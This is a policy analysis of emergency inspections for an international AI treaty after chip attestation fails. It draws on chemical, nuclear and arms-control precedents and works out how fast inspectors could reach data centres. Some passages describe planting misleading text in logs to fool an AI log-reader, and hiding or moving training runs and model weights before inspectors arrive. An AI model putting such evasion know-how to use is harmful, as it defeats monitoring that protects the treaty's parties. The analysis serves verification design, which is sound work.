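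Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can object in advance to an inspector on the OPCW's list, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it cannot have an accepted inspector removed from that team. A similar rule for AI would require states to object early enough for the agency to train a replacement. The rule would work only if the roster had several people for each scarce skill, from different countries and employers.

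### What AI systems could take over

AI systems could reduce the need for scarce experts, most easily by reading logs. Suppose, for illustration, that a data center runs 5,000 jobs a month and an expert can review 20 a day. Reviewing them all would take 250 working days. If an AI model read the logs first and flagged 2 percent of the jobs, the expert would need only five days to review those. Models could also check declared jobs against power readings, compare photographs of circuit boards with reference images, and translate technical documents. Today's models read code well enough that the main difficulty is trusting them.

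Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize or analyze information that is too sensitive to share directly with an auditor. An inspector could then ask whether a program contained a forbidden training run without seeing the program. This would remove one of the host's stronger reasons for rejecting a foreign expert.

The host would worry that the summary might leak secrets. Inspectors would worry that the host had altered the model to ignore violations or placed text in the logs to mislead it. A neutral supplier would be hard to find, since American and Chinese companies make most of the strongest models.

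An openly published model would help, because both sides could test the same copy on logs with planted violations. But tests may not reveal whether its developer trained it to overlook a particular signal. Each side could instead supply its own model to read the same logs, and human experts could examine anything either model flagged. A host would then gain little by corrupting its own model. However, a hostile state could make its model raise constant false alarms, so the agreement would need to limit how many jobs each side could query.

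Both sides would also have to know which model was running on the inspection computer. Attestation would normally prove this, but in this scenario it has failed. Inspectors could instead bring the computer, load the model while the host watched, and leave the machine behind afterwards so that it could not carry secrets out. Experts would still have to review a random sample of the jobs the model had cleared, because one model used at 50 sites would repeat the same mistake at all of them.

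## Who orders the inspection: the record of challenge and special inspections

Trained inspectors also need someone with the authority and the will to send them. The chemical and nuclear treaties provide the authority, but hardly anyone has used it outside the routine schedule. The OPCW confirmed in July 2025 that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. No request had become public by late 2026. The IAEA has attempted at most two special inspections, and only one went ahead.

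A surge of inspections after a failed hardware check might meet the same reluctance, depending on why governments held back. Some of their likely reasons apply only when one state accuses another.

### How a challenge inspection would start

Legally, a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is easy to start. Any member state can request one, and SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* counts 193 members in December 2025. The request names the suspected state, the site, the suspected violation and the place where inspectors will enter the country. It goes to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop where 28 experts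 worked through a fictional case.

Trapp explains that the council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its full membership votes to do so, which is 31 of 41 members. Absences and abstentions therefore favor the inspection, which goes ahead if at least 11 members don't vote to block it. The inspectors then work to a timetable measured in hours.

By 2002, at least eight countries had run trial challenge inspections, including Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Tucker notes that these trials involved only about ten inspectors each, while a real inspection of a large military or chemical site could need far more. In the workshop's fictional case, the OPCW needed 30 inspectors and had to plan cuts in its routine visits to pay for them. The expense would be inconvenient for the agency, but it does little to explain why no government has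 requested a challenge inspection.

### Three accused states and no requests

By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, which Iran denied. In January of that year John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said that challenge inspections "may in some cases be the most appropriate mechanism" for such concerns. The United States did not request one. In 2018 Kenneth Ward, the American ambassador to the OPCW, told other members more specifically that Iran had failed to declare a plant for filling aerial bombs and maintained a program to obtain banned toxic munitions, according to The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018). Challenge inspections are meant for cases like an undeclared plant, but again no request followed.

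Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, during its civil war. Researchers have documented at least 336 chemical attacks in that war and attributed about 98 percent of them to the government. On April 7, 2018, a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to chemical weapons. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

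OPCW inspectors had already visited one of the three targets, the Barzah research center outside Damascus, where the Executive Council ordered twice-yearly inspections in 2016. The two most recent inspections before the strike had found no chemicals on the convention's control lists and no activity that broke its rules. Greengarden doubts that these results meant much. Syria learned of the first inspection on January 19, 2017, postponed it over security concerns and admitted the team on February 25, so it had more than five weeks to move anything incriminating. The inspectors also did not see every area on that visit.

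In the third case, 45 states demanded answers from Russia through the OPCW after the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020. Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* describes their next options as a group of experts to examine the evidence, then a special session of the council. In February 2026, two years after Navalny died in prison, five European countries accused Russia of murdering him with a chemical weapon, according to *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a commentary page from FDD, a Washington research institute.

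On March 5, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom formally asked Russia for clarification, very probably about Navalny. Russia answered eight days later (OPCW, *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation*, 2026), and France was still writing to the OPCW about the exchange in May (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). Article IX of the convention provides for both clarification requests and challenge inspections, so the five governments could have requested an inspection, the stronger procedure, but chose to ask for clarification.

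### Why governments held back

One explanation is that states fear an inspection would find nothing. Tucker thinks even a good inspection is unlikely to uncover a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, and that a badly run one could damage the convention's credibility. This explanation fits Iran, which could have emptied a plant before inspectors arrived. It fits Syria even better, because chlorine has many lawful uses and counts as a chemical weapon only if someone intends to use it as one. Finding nothing can also hurt the accuser. Once inspectors had reported nothing wrong at Barzah, Syria could cite the result in its defense.

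A request might also expose intelligence, since the accuser has to name a site and explain the concern. That could explain American caution over Iran in 2002, but it fits later cases less well. Ward described the suspected bomb-filling plant in front of the whole OPCW. In Syria, three governments revealed which sites they suspected by bombing them. Greengarden quotes the arms control specialist Paul Walker, who asked why a government with enough intelligence to aim missiles did not use it to request an inspection. A government might answer that a missile strike, unlike a request, doesn't oblige it to explain how it knew about the site.

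Tucker also lists the fear of retaliation. Cuba has accused the United States of violating the convention at Guantanamo Bay, so an American official could easily imagine a retaliatory inspection of an American base. But this fear explains the restraint of states with secret programs to protect better than that of other states. Several of the 193 members must distrust Iran or Syria and have no sensitive chemical sites of their own, and none of them requested a challenge inspection either.

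A powerful ally can do little to prevent an inspection, but it can do more to block a finding or penalties afterwards. Russia supported Syria's government throughout the war, but it would have needed 30 other votes on the council to block a request. Ordinary council decisions take two-thirds of the members, or 28 votes, so 14 members can prevent a finding that a state broke the convention. The UN Security Council decides on the most serious penalties, and Russia has a veto there. Trapp describes how the Syrian attacks and the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, polarized the OPCW's governing bodies.

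States probably avoid challenge inspections mainly because milder procedures are available. According to the OPCW, states have asked for ad hoc missions instead, and the agency has run such missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Trapp adds that the agency preferred from the beginning to treat lapses as implementation problems rather than call them non-compliance. The German and British governments wanted the inspectors to come, so nobody had to force them to grant access. However, a mission to a victim's hospital can identify a poison but can't search the laboratory suspected of making it.

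The availability of milder procedures explains quite well why governments were reluctant to request challenge inspections in Syria and Russia, but not in Iran, where the United States mostly made public accusations. It seems most likely that the United States expected a weak result from an inspection of Iran and wanted to protect its sources. This is a judgment, since governments seldom publish their reasons for not acting. The reluctance may also reinforce itself. Tucker expected the first challenge inspection to set the tone for all later ones, which gives every government a reason to wait for a perfect case.

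### Whether an unused right deters

Bolton called the challenge inspection a deterrent to would-be violators. If he is right, nobody has requested one because states that might have hidden weapons decided not to, knowing that inspectors could go anywhere. The convention's members have declared 97 former production facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty with notes on its precedents. Fear of a challenge may have prompted some of those declarations, but honest governments would have made them anyway, so the number doesn't show whether the deterrent worked.

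Syria provides better evidence, because Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and its successor has been helping the OPCW. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts who had worked for Assad disclosed a location with undeclared items. Inspectors visited it early in 2026, after a security delay, according to OPCW (2026). In May, another team searched several undeclared sites, and AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the agency had found dozens of munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Any member could have demanded an inspection of those places for more than a decade, but that possibility did not persuade Assad to give up the weapons. But Assad was fighting a civil war with Russian support and may have been unusually hard to deter.

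Testimony from Assad's former experts could help decide between the two readings. They could say whether anyone in the program ever planned for a challenge inspection. The right to request one had some effect, even in Syria, if they moved or destroyed weapons because they feared an inspection, and none if the possibility never came up. If other governments rushed to correct their declarations in the months after a first request, that would also suggest that they had not taken the right seriously until then.

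Deterring violations with the threat of inspection is a poor substitute for the evidence that states lose when attestation fails, because an inspection that never happens produces no evidence.

### The IAEA: one invitation and one refusal

Carlson (2020) writes in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* that the IAEA must ask for a state's agreement before a special inspection, and that if the state refuses, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states. The default is the opposite under the chemical convention, where a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 governments object.

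The IAEA had the power on paper to conduct special inspections since the early 1970s, but did not use it for the first two decades. In 1991, after Iraq's secret weapons program came to light, Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, asked the board to affirm the power. Dembinski (1995), in *North Korea, IAEA Special Inspections, and the Future of the Nonproliferation Regime*, writes that a group of developing countries resisted and that a resolution took another year. As a compromise, the board decided that special inspections should happen "in rare occasions only", according to Heinonen (2010), in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*.

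#### Romania, 1992

Under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romanian scientists separated plutonium without reporting it. In May 1992, the government that replaced his invited the IAEA to investigate, and the director general reported the results in September. The affair attracted almost no attention. Romania's new leaders had nothing to lose from an inquiry into a regime they had overthrown.

#### North Korea, 1993

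North Korea claimed to have separated only 90 grams of plutonium, in a trial in 1990, but samples that inspectors analyzed in 1992 contradicted this. To find out how much the country had made, inspectors wanted to examine waste at two storage sites that North Korea had concealed in its Yongbyon nuclear complex. The United States had told the agency about the sites.

North Korea turned down an informal request, so on February 9, 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection. The board backed the request on February 25. On March 12, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1, the board declared that North Korea was violating its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. Dembinski notes that this was the first such referral in the agency's history. It came 51 days after the formal request.

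The Security Council then accomplished little. China opposed any mention of sanctions, and the matter passed to negotiations, during which North Korea suspended its withdrawal. Six inspectors entered the country in March 1994, but North Korea denied them access it had already agreed to, and they found a broken seal at the plutonium plant. The board referred the case to the Security Council again. North Korea then emptied its reactor before inspectors could watch. The fuel it removed contained enough plutonium for three to five bombs, and the removal made the reactor's history harder to reconstruct.

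In October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its main plants at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. Carlson explains that the agreement put off a full accounting until a large part of a new reactor project was complete. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, before that point, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA's February 1993 inspection request had exposed a violation, but the agency never got the inspection.

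#### Two cases, one case or none

Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, counts Romania and North Korea as the only two attempts at a special inspection. Dembinski calls North Korea the "first test case". They differ because Romania's government wanted the visit, so it was a special inspection under the legal provision but not a test of whether the agency could insist on one. The IAEA has completed only the Romanian inspection and has never completed one against a host's wishes.

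#### Syria and the inspection nobody ordered

In 2007 Israel reportedly bombed a building at Deir al-Zour, in the Syrian desert. The IAEA later found uranium particles there, and satellite images and purchasing records suggested that Syria had been building a reactor. Syria was reluctant to give the agency access to the relevant sites, people and documents. Heinonen argued in November 2010 that the case met every condition for a special inspection. He complained that officials had come to treat "rare" as meaning that the agency never needed to use this power, when the board should have taken it to mean "when necessary".

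Heinonen blames the agency's reluctance but does not give the board's side. The unsuccessful attempt in North Korea may have contributed. A Syrian refusal would have sent the dispute to the Security Council, where Russia could veto any penalty, and a second failure would have made the power to order special inspections look even weaker. The IAEA could also point to cases it had settled without using the power. Heinonen notes that it could have invoked special inspections in South Korea and Libya but did not need to, because both governments gave it the access it wanted.

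Many states have since accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit other locations to resolve a question, after giving the state a chance to explain. Such a visit is less accusatory, but the agency still depends on the state's cooperation. When Iran kept inspectors away from its bombed sites, the United States responded in June 2026 by seeking a board resolution urging Iran to let inspections resume, according to The Algemeiner's *IAEA Calls on Iran to ‘Re-Engage’ as West Pressures It With Resolution* (2026).

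### Inspections that need no accusation

States have been much more willing to use inspections when they did not have to give a reason. START I, a 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, according to the notes to the draft AI treaty.

New START, which succeeded that agreement in 2011, gave the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year. Ten could take place at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts showed them how many warheads it carried. Neither side had to give a reason for its choice. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before March 2020. Full use of both quotas for nine years would have been 324, so they used nearly all the inspections they were allowed. Governments lose any quota inspections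 they don't use that year, but they can put off a challenge inspection until the next.

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, not because of cheating. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia kept the inspectors out, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working on equal terms. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later without another inspection.

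The quotas allowed inspections without an accusation, but they could not make a host admit inspectors once relations had collapsed. The pause also ended the habit of regular visits, so Russia could avoid inspections by declining to restart them, which is less conspicuous than turning away a team at the airport.

#### Three or seven inspections a year

The size of an inspection quota is a political question. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some suspicious tremors would need an on-site inspection. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept, and that neither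 came from a technical expert.

Suppose that a country records 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, that five are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would have a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. Inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors. No calculation can show whether a 28 or 55 percent chance is enough.

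The governments also disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on a full ban. The treaty they signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, the one category that needed inspectors. Negotiators on AI could do the same by limiting only what they can check from a distance. Daley also warns that each additional means of checking may reveal something of strategic value. A host will therefore resist each additional inspection, however good the technical argument for it.

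Existing quotas would be too small for a surge in inspections after hardware or cryptographic checks failed. At 18 inspections a year, a team would need almost three years to visit 50 data centers once. An AI agreement would need a larger emergency quota, and states would have to agree on it in advance, because after a failure each government would know which number suited it.

### What changes when a chip fails and nobody is a suspect

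A publicly known chip flaw removes several of the reasons that probably kept governments from requesting challenge inspections. The comparison below is a judgment, because this situation has not arisen under any treaty.

| Reason to hold back from an accusation | After a public flaw in the chips |
|---|---|
| The inspection may find nothing | A clean result is what most states hope for |
| A request may expose intelligence | Everyone already knows about the flaw |
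| The accused may retaliate | Every state that uses the chips receives inspectors anyway |
| An ally may shield the suspect | Still applies if a state refuses entry |
| Milder procedures are available | Still applies, since governments can ask for statements or wait for new hardware |

The advantage is smaller when the flaw affects only one side. If China used only Chinese chips and the United States only American ones, a flaw in one design would lead to inspections in only one country. That country's government would probably take them as an accusation, whatever the treaty called them. A secret flaw would also bring back the problem of protecting intelligence sources. A state that learned from a spy that its rival could forge signatures could demand inspections and risk exposing the spy, or keep quiet and lose confidence in a system that everyone else still trusted.

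A technical failure also creates a new difficulty. An accuser wants the inspection to happen, but after a technical failure each government wants inspectors in the other's data centers and would rather not have them in its own. Both might decide that a year or two of uncertainty is preferable to inspections, particularly if their companies object to the interruption. A surge that has to be requested could then fail because nobody requests it, as the chemical procedure has.

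One published draft treaty would make this worse. Article X of *If Anyone Builds It* requires a majority of an executive council to approve each challenge inspection and allows at most 20 per year in any one country. If that council had 41 members like the OPCW's, an inspection would need 21 votes in favor, whereas an OPCW inspection needs only 11 members who decline to block it. A country with 25 large data centers could not have a challenge inspection at every one within a year. These limits are sensible for accusations because they protect states from harassment, but they would hinder a surge of inspections, so a treaty that relied on a surge would need a separate procedure for it.

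#### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger would solve the problem of who asks for an inspection. The treaty would name an event, and inspections would begin when it occurred, without a request or a vote. Uppsala University's *Trust but Quantify* scores 31 arms control agreements on the strength of their verification. One of its six measures is whether inspections start automatically or on request. The score describes what negotiators wrote down, and users can change the weight of each measure, so it can't show that automatic inspections catch more violations. In *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, Schwab asks whether the triggers in nuclear agreements could carry over to AI, and treats the lack of adequate physical inspection as one way AI differs.

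The most concrete version is the monitoring plan by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, from the same Uppsala research sprint, in which an anomaly prompts an inspection. Daley imagines a similar arrangement for a US-China agreement, in which a joint secretariat asks for access when the evidence suggests a violation. Both arrangements could work well while the instruments are sound, but a broken attestation system produces no anomaly, because a forged signature looks exactly like a genuine one. The trigger for a surge in inspections therefore has to be the condition of the instruments themselves, much as the IAEA's rules require a prompt report of a broken seal whether or not any material is missing.

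The event then needs a definition that a government or a chip company can't dispute for months. For example, a manufacturer that never promised protection against physical attacks might deny that such an attack had broken anything. A practical test would be to demonstrate a forgery. The inspectorate would buy several chips on the open market and write a false statement. Anyone claiming to have broken the system would have to return that statement with valid signatures from those chips. A successful forgery would prove the failure, and the inspectorate wouldn't have to judge a scientific paper or anyone's motives. Using several chips would help distinguish a general weakness from a single leaked key, which may only need to be canceled.

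A government could abuse this trigger by keeping a flaw it had found secret until inspections would hurt its rival most, perhaps just before the rival finished an important project. It would gain less from this because inspectors would also enter its own data centers. Frequent small flaws would be a more ordinary problem. If each one brought inspectors to 50 sites, governments would soon look for a way out of the agreement. The treaty could therefore let the council cancel a surge under the OPCW's three-quarters rule, which would require broad agreement that the flaw was minor. In a treaty between only two states, both would have to agree to cancel, which would let them avoid inspection whenever it suited them both.

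The trigger would probably work best if it increased an inspection quota that states were already using. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that challenge inspections are concentrated in agreements run by multilateral institutions, so an American-Chinese agreement that relied on them would have little precedent. There is much better precedent for a yearly quota. Each side might have 18 routine visits in a normal year and 60 in the year after a proven failure. Officials on both sides would already know the forms, escorts and buildings, and the additional visits would look similar to the routine ones.

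An automatic trigger cannot force a state to let inspectors in, but it would make refusing them an open violation of the agreement. The other side could then respond without proving that a forbidden computation took place. Without such a trigger, there may be no violation to respond to, because a state that declines to request an inspection breaks no rule, and a state whose chips turn out to be flawed has done nothing wrong.

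## How soon inspectors could get in

An automatic trigger would settle whether inspectors come, but not how quickly. Seven stages separate a flaw in the chips from an inspector at the machines:

1. Discovery: someone finds the flaw and reports it to the inspectorate.
2. Decision: a council votes, or an automatic trigger takes effect.
3. Notice: the inspectorate tells the host that a team is coming.
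4. Travel: the team flies in with its equipment.
5. Entry: border officials check passports, visas and instruments.
6. Negotiation: the team and the host agree on the boundary of the area to inspect.
7. Access: escorts take the inspectors to the machines.

Treaties set deadlines for most of these stages but not for discovery, which could take the longest. Security researchers often report a flaw privately to the manufacturer and publish months later, once the manufacturer has prepared a response. This delay protects ordinary customers, but it could also mean that a chip company, and perhaps its government, knew the signatures were worthless while a rival state still relied on them. If a demonstrated forgery were needed to trigger an inspection, buying the chips and running the test would probably add several days.

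### The chemical weapons timetable

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X* sets out a detailed timetable for the later stages. It applies to challenge inspections, so states have tried it only in exercises. The clock starts when the inspectors land at the point of entry, usually an airport. At a site that the host has never declared, the slowest sequence the rules allow is:

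- **12 hours before landing:** The host learns which site the team will inspect. The inspectorate may give more notice than this, but not less.
- **12 hours after landing:** The host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
- **24 hours:** Talks at the airport about the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected, must end.
- **36 hours:** The host must have brought the team to the site.
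- **108 hours:** After up to 72 more hours of talks at the site, the host must let the team inside.

With the minimum notice, the host has 120 hours (five days) between learning the location and opening the gate. The host can use up time by disputing the perimeter, but it can't exclude a building this way, because any perimeter it proposes must enclose the whole area that the accuser named. After the gate opens, the two sides still have to negotiate how much the inspectors may see inside.

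The process is much faster at a chemical plant that the host has already declared. The declared boundary normally serves as the perimeter, the team must reach it within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing before access may last no more than three hours. These limits add up to 27 hours after landing, or 39 hours after notification if the host gets the minimum 12 hours' notice.

An inspection may last up to 84 hours, which is long enough to check a sample of 295 servers. It can be extended only if the host agrees. The inspectors have 72 hours after returning to their office to submit a preliminary report. On the slowest timetable, other governments would receive the first findings about 12 days after the host received notice.

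### Notice periods in other treaties

The IAEA's closest equivalent is complementary access, a visit under the additional protocol. The table compares its timetable with those for chemical weapons inspections, New START inspections and on-site inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force.

| Inspection | Notice to the host | Longest delay after landing |
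|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection, undeclared site | At least 12 hours before landing | 108 hours |
| Chemical challenge inspection, declared industrial plant | At least 12 hours before landing | 27 hours |
| IAEA complementary access, other locations | At least 24 hours before reaching the location | No separate period |
| IAEA complementary access, at a site inspectors are already visiting | At least 2 hours, or less in exceptional circumstances | None |
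| New START | At least 32 hours before landing, with the site named up to 4 hours after landing | 29 hours |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | At least 24 hours before landing | 36 hours to reach the area |

The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* notes that the 24-hour rule covers any location the IAEA specifies. Travel inside the country does not extend the period. Under an American regulation, *Section 784.4*, the 24 hours run until the inspectors arrive at the location itself. The government notifies the owner as soon as possible, so a company may have less than a day to prepare. It can use that time for legitimate purposes, such as identifying export-controlled technology.

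New START kept the destination secret for longer. The host knew that a team was coming, but the inspectors could wait until four hours after landing to name the base. The host then had 24 hours to take them there and one hour for briefings, so the staff at the base had at most 25 hours' warning.

The test-ban treaty is the slowest. Its council has up to 96 hours to approve a request, the team must arrive within six days of the request, and inspectors may then search for up to 130 days. The delay may be tolerable partly because aftershocks and radioactive gases from an underground explosion can persist for weeks. A training run leaves no comparable lasting evidence, so a treaty on AI would have less reason to accept such a delay.

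New START also allowed each side only one inspection at a time on the other's territory, a rule that would severely slow a surge of inspections. At three days per visit, inspecting 25 data centers in one country would take 75 days.

All these deadlines assume that the host complies. Even with its trained roster, UNMOVIC took 19 days after the Security Council's resolution to carry out its first inspection in Iraq, and Syria took 37 days to admit the OPCW to Barzah. Five days is therefore a fair estimate if the host cooperates, but an optimistic one if it is hostile.

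### How much computation fits into the delay

The length of a training run depends on its size, the number of chips and how fast each chip works:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's theoretical speed. Ten thousand chips then perform 4 × 10¹⁸ per second, and a run of 10²⁴ operations takes 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days.

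| Size of the run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 289 days | 29 days |

These times assume that the whole site works on a single run and that adding chips does not reduce efficiency. The seven-hour figure is too low, because a small run does not divide well among 100,000 chips. But many newer chips are faster than an H100, and chips three times as fast would finish the 29-day runs in less than ten days.

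On the five-day timetable, a run of 10²⁴ operations on 10,000 chips could start when the host received notice and finish two days before inspectors entered. Many operators could assemble that many chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, which is 2,000 times as many.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations. At the assumed speed, 10,000 chips could repeat that training in less than 12 days, and 100,000 chips in little more than a day.

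The proposal would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, so it does not depend on their arriving in time. It would also ban concentrations of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors who visited only after an alarm would be a much weaker safeguard for the same limit.

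By contrast, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29 days on 100,000 chips, so inspectors who entered after five days would arrive when a run that started at the time of notice was about 17 percent complete. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. They include models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

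*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more, and that the implications depend on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require. Nesov's caution is reasonable, but the trend is still unfavorable for inspectors. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶. The report also says that Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. If a treaty set its limit at 10²⁵, a site with 100,000 chips could exceed it in 2.9 days.

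Inspectors who arrive before a run ends may still miss it. The operator can save a checkpoint, stop the run and use the chips for permitted work until the inspectors leave. If they stay for the full 84 hours, a 29-day run takes about 33 days. To keep the operator from resuming the run, some inspectors would have to stay, or leave behind instruments the operator could not fool.

### What a host could hide in the time available

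A host can hide most of the software evidence before an inspector could board a plane. Stopping a run and loading a permitted program takes minutes. The finished Llama 3.1 405B model is about 810 gigabytes. Copying it to another building would take just over a minute over a 100-gigabit link, and copying it to a portable disk at one gigabyte per second would take about 14 minutes. The checkpoint needed to resume training is several times larger, but a fast link could still move it in minutes. The operator can also change the network settings from a keyboard, for instance to make it look as if groups of chips could never exchange data.

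Physical changes take longer. If each of 100,000 chips has its own fast network cable and a worker needs a minute to unplug one, 20 people working around the clock would need three and a half days to finish. They could separate the chips sooner by disconnecting only the main links between groups, but inspectors would examine those cables first.

Removing the servers is even harder. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers. If two workers need 20 minutes to disconnect a server and load it onto a truck, 20 pairs could remove them all in about 21 hours. The same workers would need almost nine days to empty a site with 12,500 servers. These times rest on rough assumptions, and a host that had rehearsed could be faster.

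Under the chemical weapons timetable, the host gets at least 12 hours' notice and doesn't have to log vehicles until 12 hours after the inspectors land. That leaves at least 24 hours, so the smaller removal could finish before logging begins. To use the chips, the host would still have to find another building with enough electricity and cooling. Removal makes more sense for chips the host never declared, because a count would reveal missing registered chips, but the empty hall would remain, along with its power supply and cooling pipes.

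The exit-monitoring rules for chemical inspections would do even less to stop someone from removing a model. Inspectors may examine vehicles leaving the site, subject to limits that protect secrets, but they may not search people or private cars. Those rules make some sense for bulky weapons or production equipment, but someone could carry a model out on a portable disk. Even searching everyone would help little if the operator could send the model over the network.

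Shorter notice would protect some checks much more than others. Reducing the notice from five days to one would make it much harder to move thousands of servers before inspectors arrive, so chip counts would be more reliable. It would do little to stop the host from deleting a program or a model. Useful evidence of a deletion would have to come from instruments that were already recording. For example, an electricity meter outside the host's control might show a sudden drop in power just after the host received notice. The drop wouldn't prove a violation, but it would give the inspectors a specific event to ask about.

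### What earlier arrangements would save

Some of the delay is paperwork that states can complete years in advance. According to the *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part II*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the OPCW sends every member the names, nationalities and qualifications of its proposed inspectors. Members then have 30 days to state whether they accept each one. If an AI inspectorate waited until a hardware check failed to send its list, a site with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations while states were still reviewing the names.

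Visas can cause a similar delay. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's fact sheet *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020) mentions one-year, multiple-entry visas for IAEA inspectors. Under New START, each side kept a list of up to 300 approved inspectors and issued their visas in advance. The two countries also gave each other's inspection aircraft standing clearance numbers. An AI inspectorate would need the same advance clearance for everyone on its emergency roster, including the scarce workload experts, and for instruments that customs might otherwise hold for days.

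A site agreement would save the most time after inspectors land, because it could settle in advance the perimeter, the entrances, the escorts and the rooms they may enter. Under the chemical rules, the timetable for a declared industrial plant is 39 hours, which is 81 hours shorter than the one for an undeclared site. Most of the large data centers in a surge would be declared, so the 39-hour timetable is the better guide. Inspectors on that timetable would still be too late to catch a run of 10²⁴ operations on 100,000 chips, but they would catch the same run on 10,000 chips about halfway through.

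Inspectors who lived at the site would avoid most of the remaining delay because they would need no flight or border check. Under a rule like the IAEA's, they could reach the machines in two hours. They might also notice unusual activity before anyone announced a flaw. Two hours would still be enough to stop a run and move the model, so even resident inspectors would need the right to enter some rooms without notice.

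Governments do not always keep continuous monitoring in place. American inspectors continuously monitored the missile plant at Votkinsk under START I, but that ended before New START. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the Bush administration agreed to end the monitoring, and Russia resisted later American efforts to restore it. New START instead required Russia to notify the United States 48 hours before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites and other national means could track it. A similar rule could cover shipments of AI chips from a data center, but not copies of a model.

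### The time before anyone knew

Faster travel shortens only the period after the flaw becomes known. If the chips had been vulnerable for two years, 10,000 of them could have completed about 250 runs of 10²⁴ operations, and 100,000 could have completed 25 runs of 10²⁶. Getting inspectors in after one day instead of five would remove only four of the more than 730 days for which the chips' use is in doubt.

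Wasil, Reed and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), want verification to detect a violation before a state gains a meaningful advantage from it. A surge of inspections cannot meet that standard for a training run that finished a year earlier. They also expect inspectors will probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorized training in a data center. After an attestation failure, inspectors might not be able to trust those logs.

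A quick response can still save evidence that would otherwise disappear. During a delay, many computer systems delete old logs automatically, cameras record over earlier footage, and employees have more time to agree on a story. As soon as the trigger took effect, the inspectorate could order every operator to stop all deletion and to send hashes of its existing logs, checkpoints and electricity records within a few hours. The operators would keep the files but could no longer alter them unnoticed while the inspection team was traveling. The hashes would not reveal whether an operator had falsified records before the hashes were sent.

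## Working inside a data center: secrecy and deception

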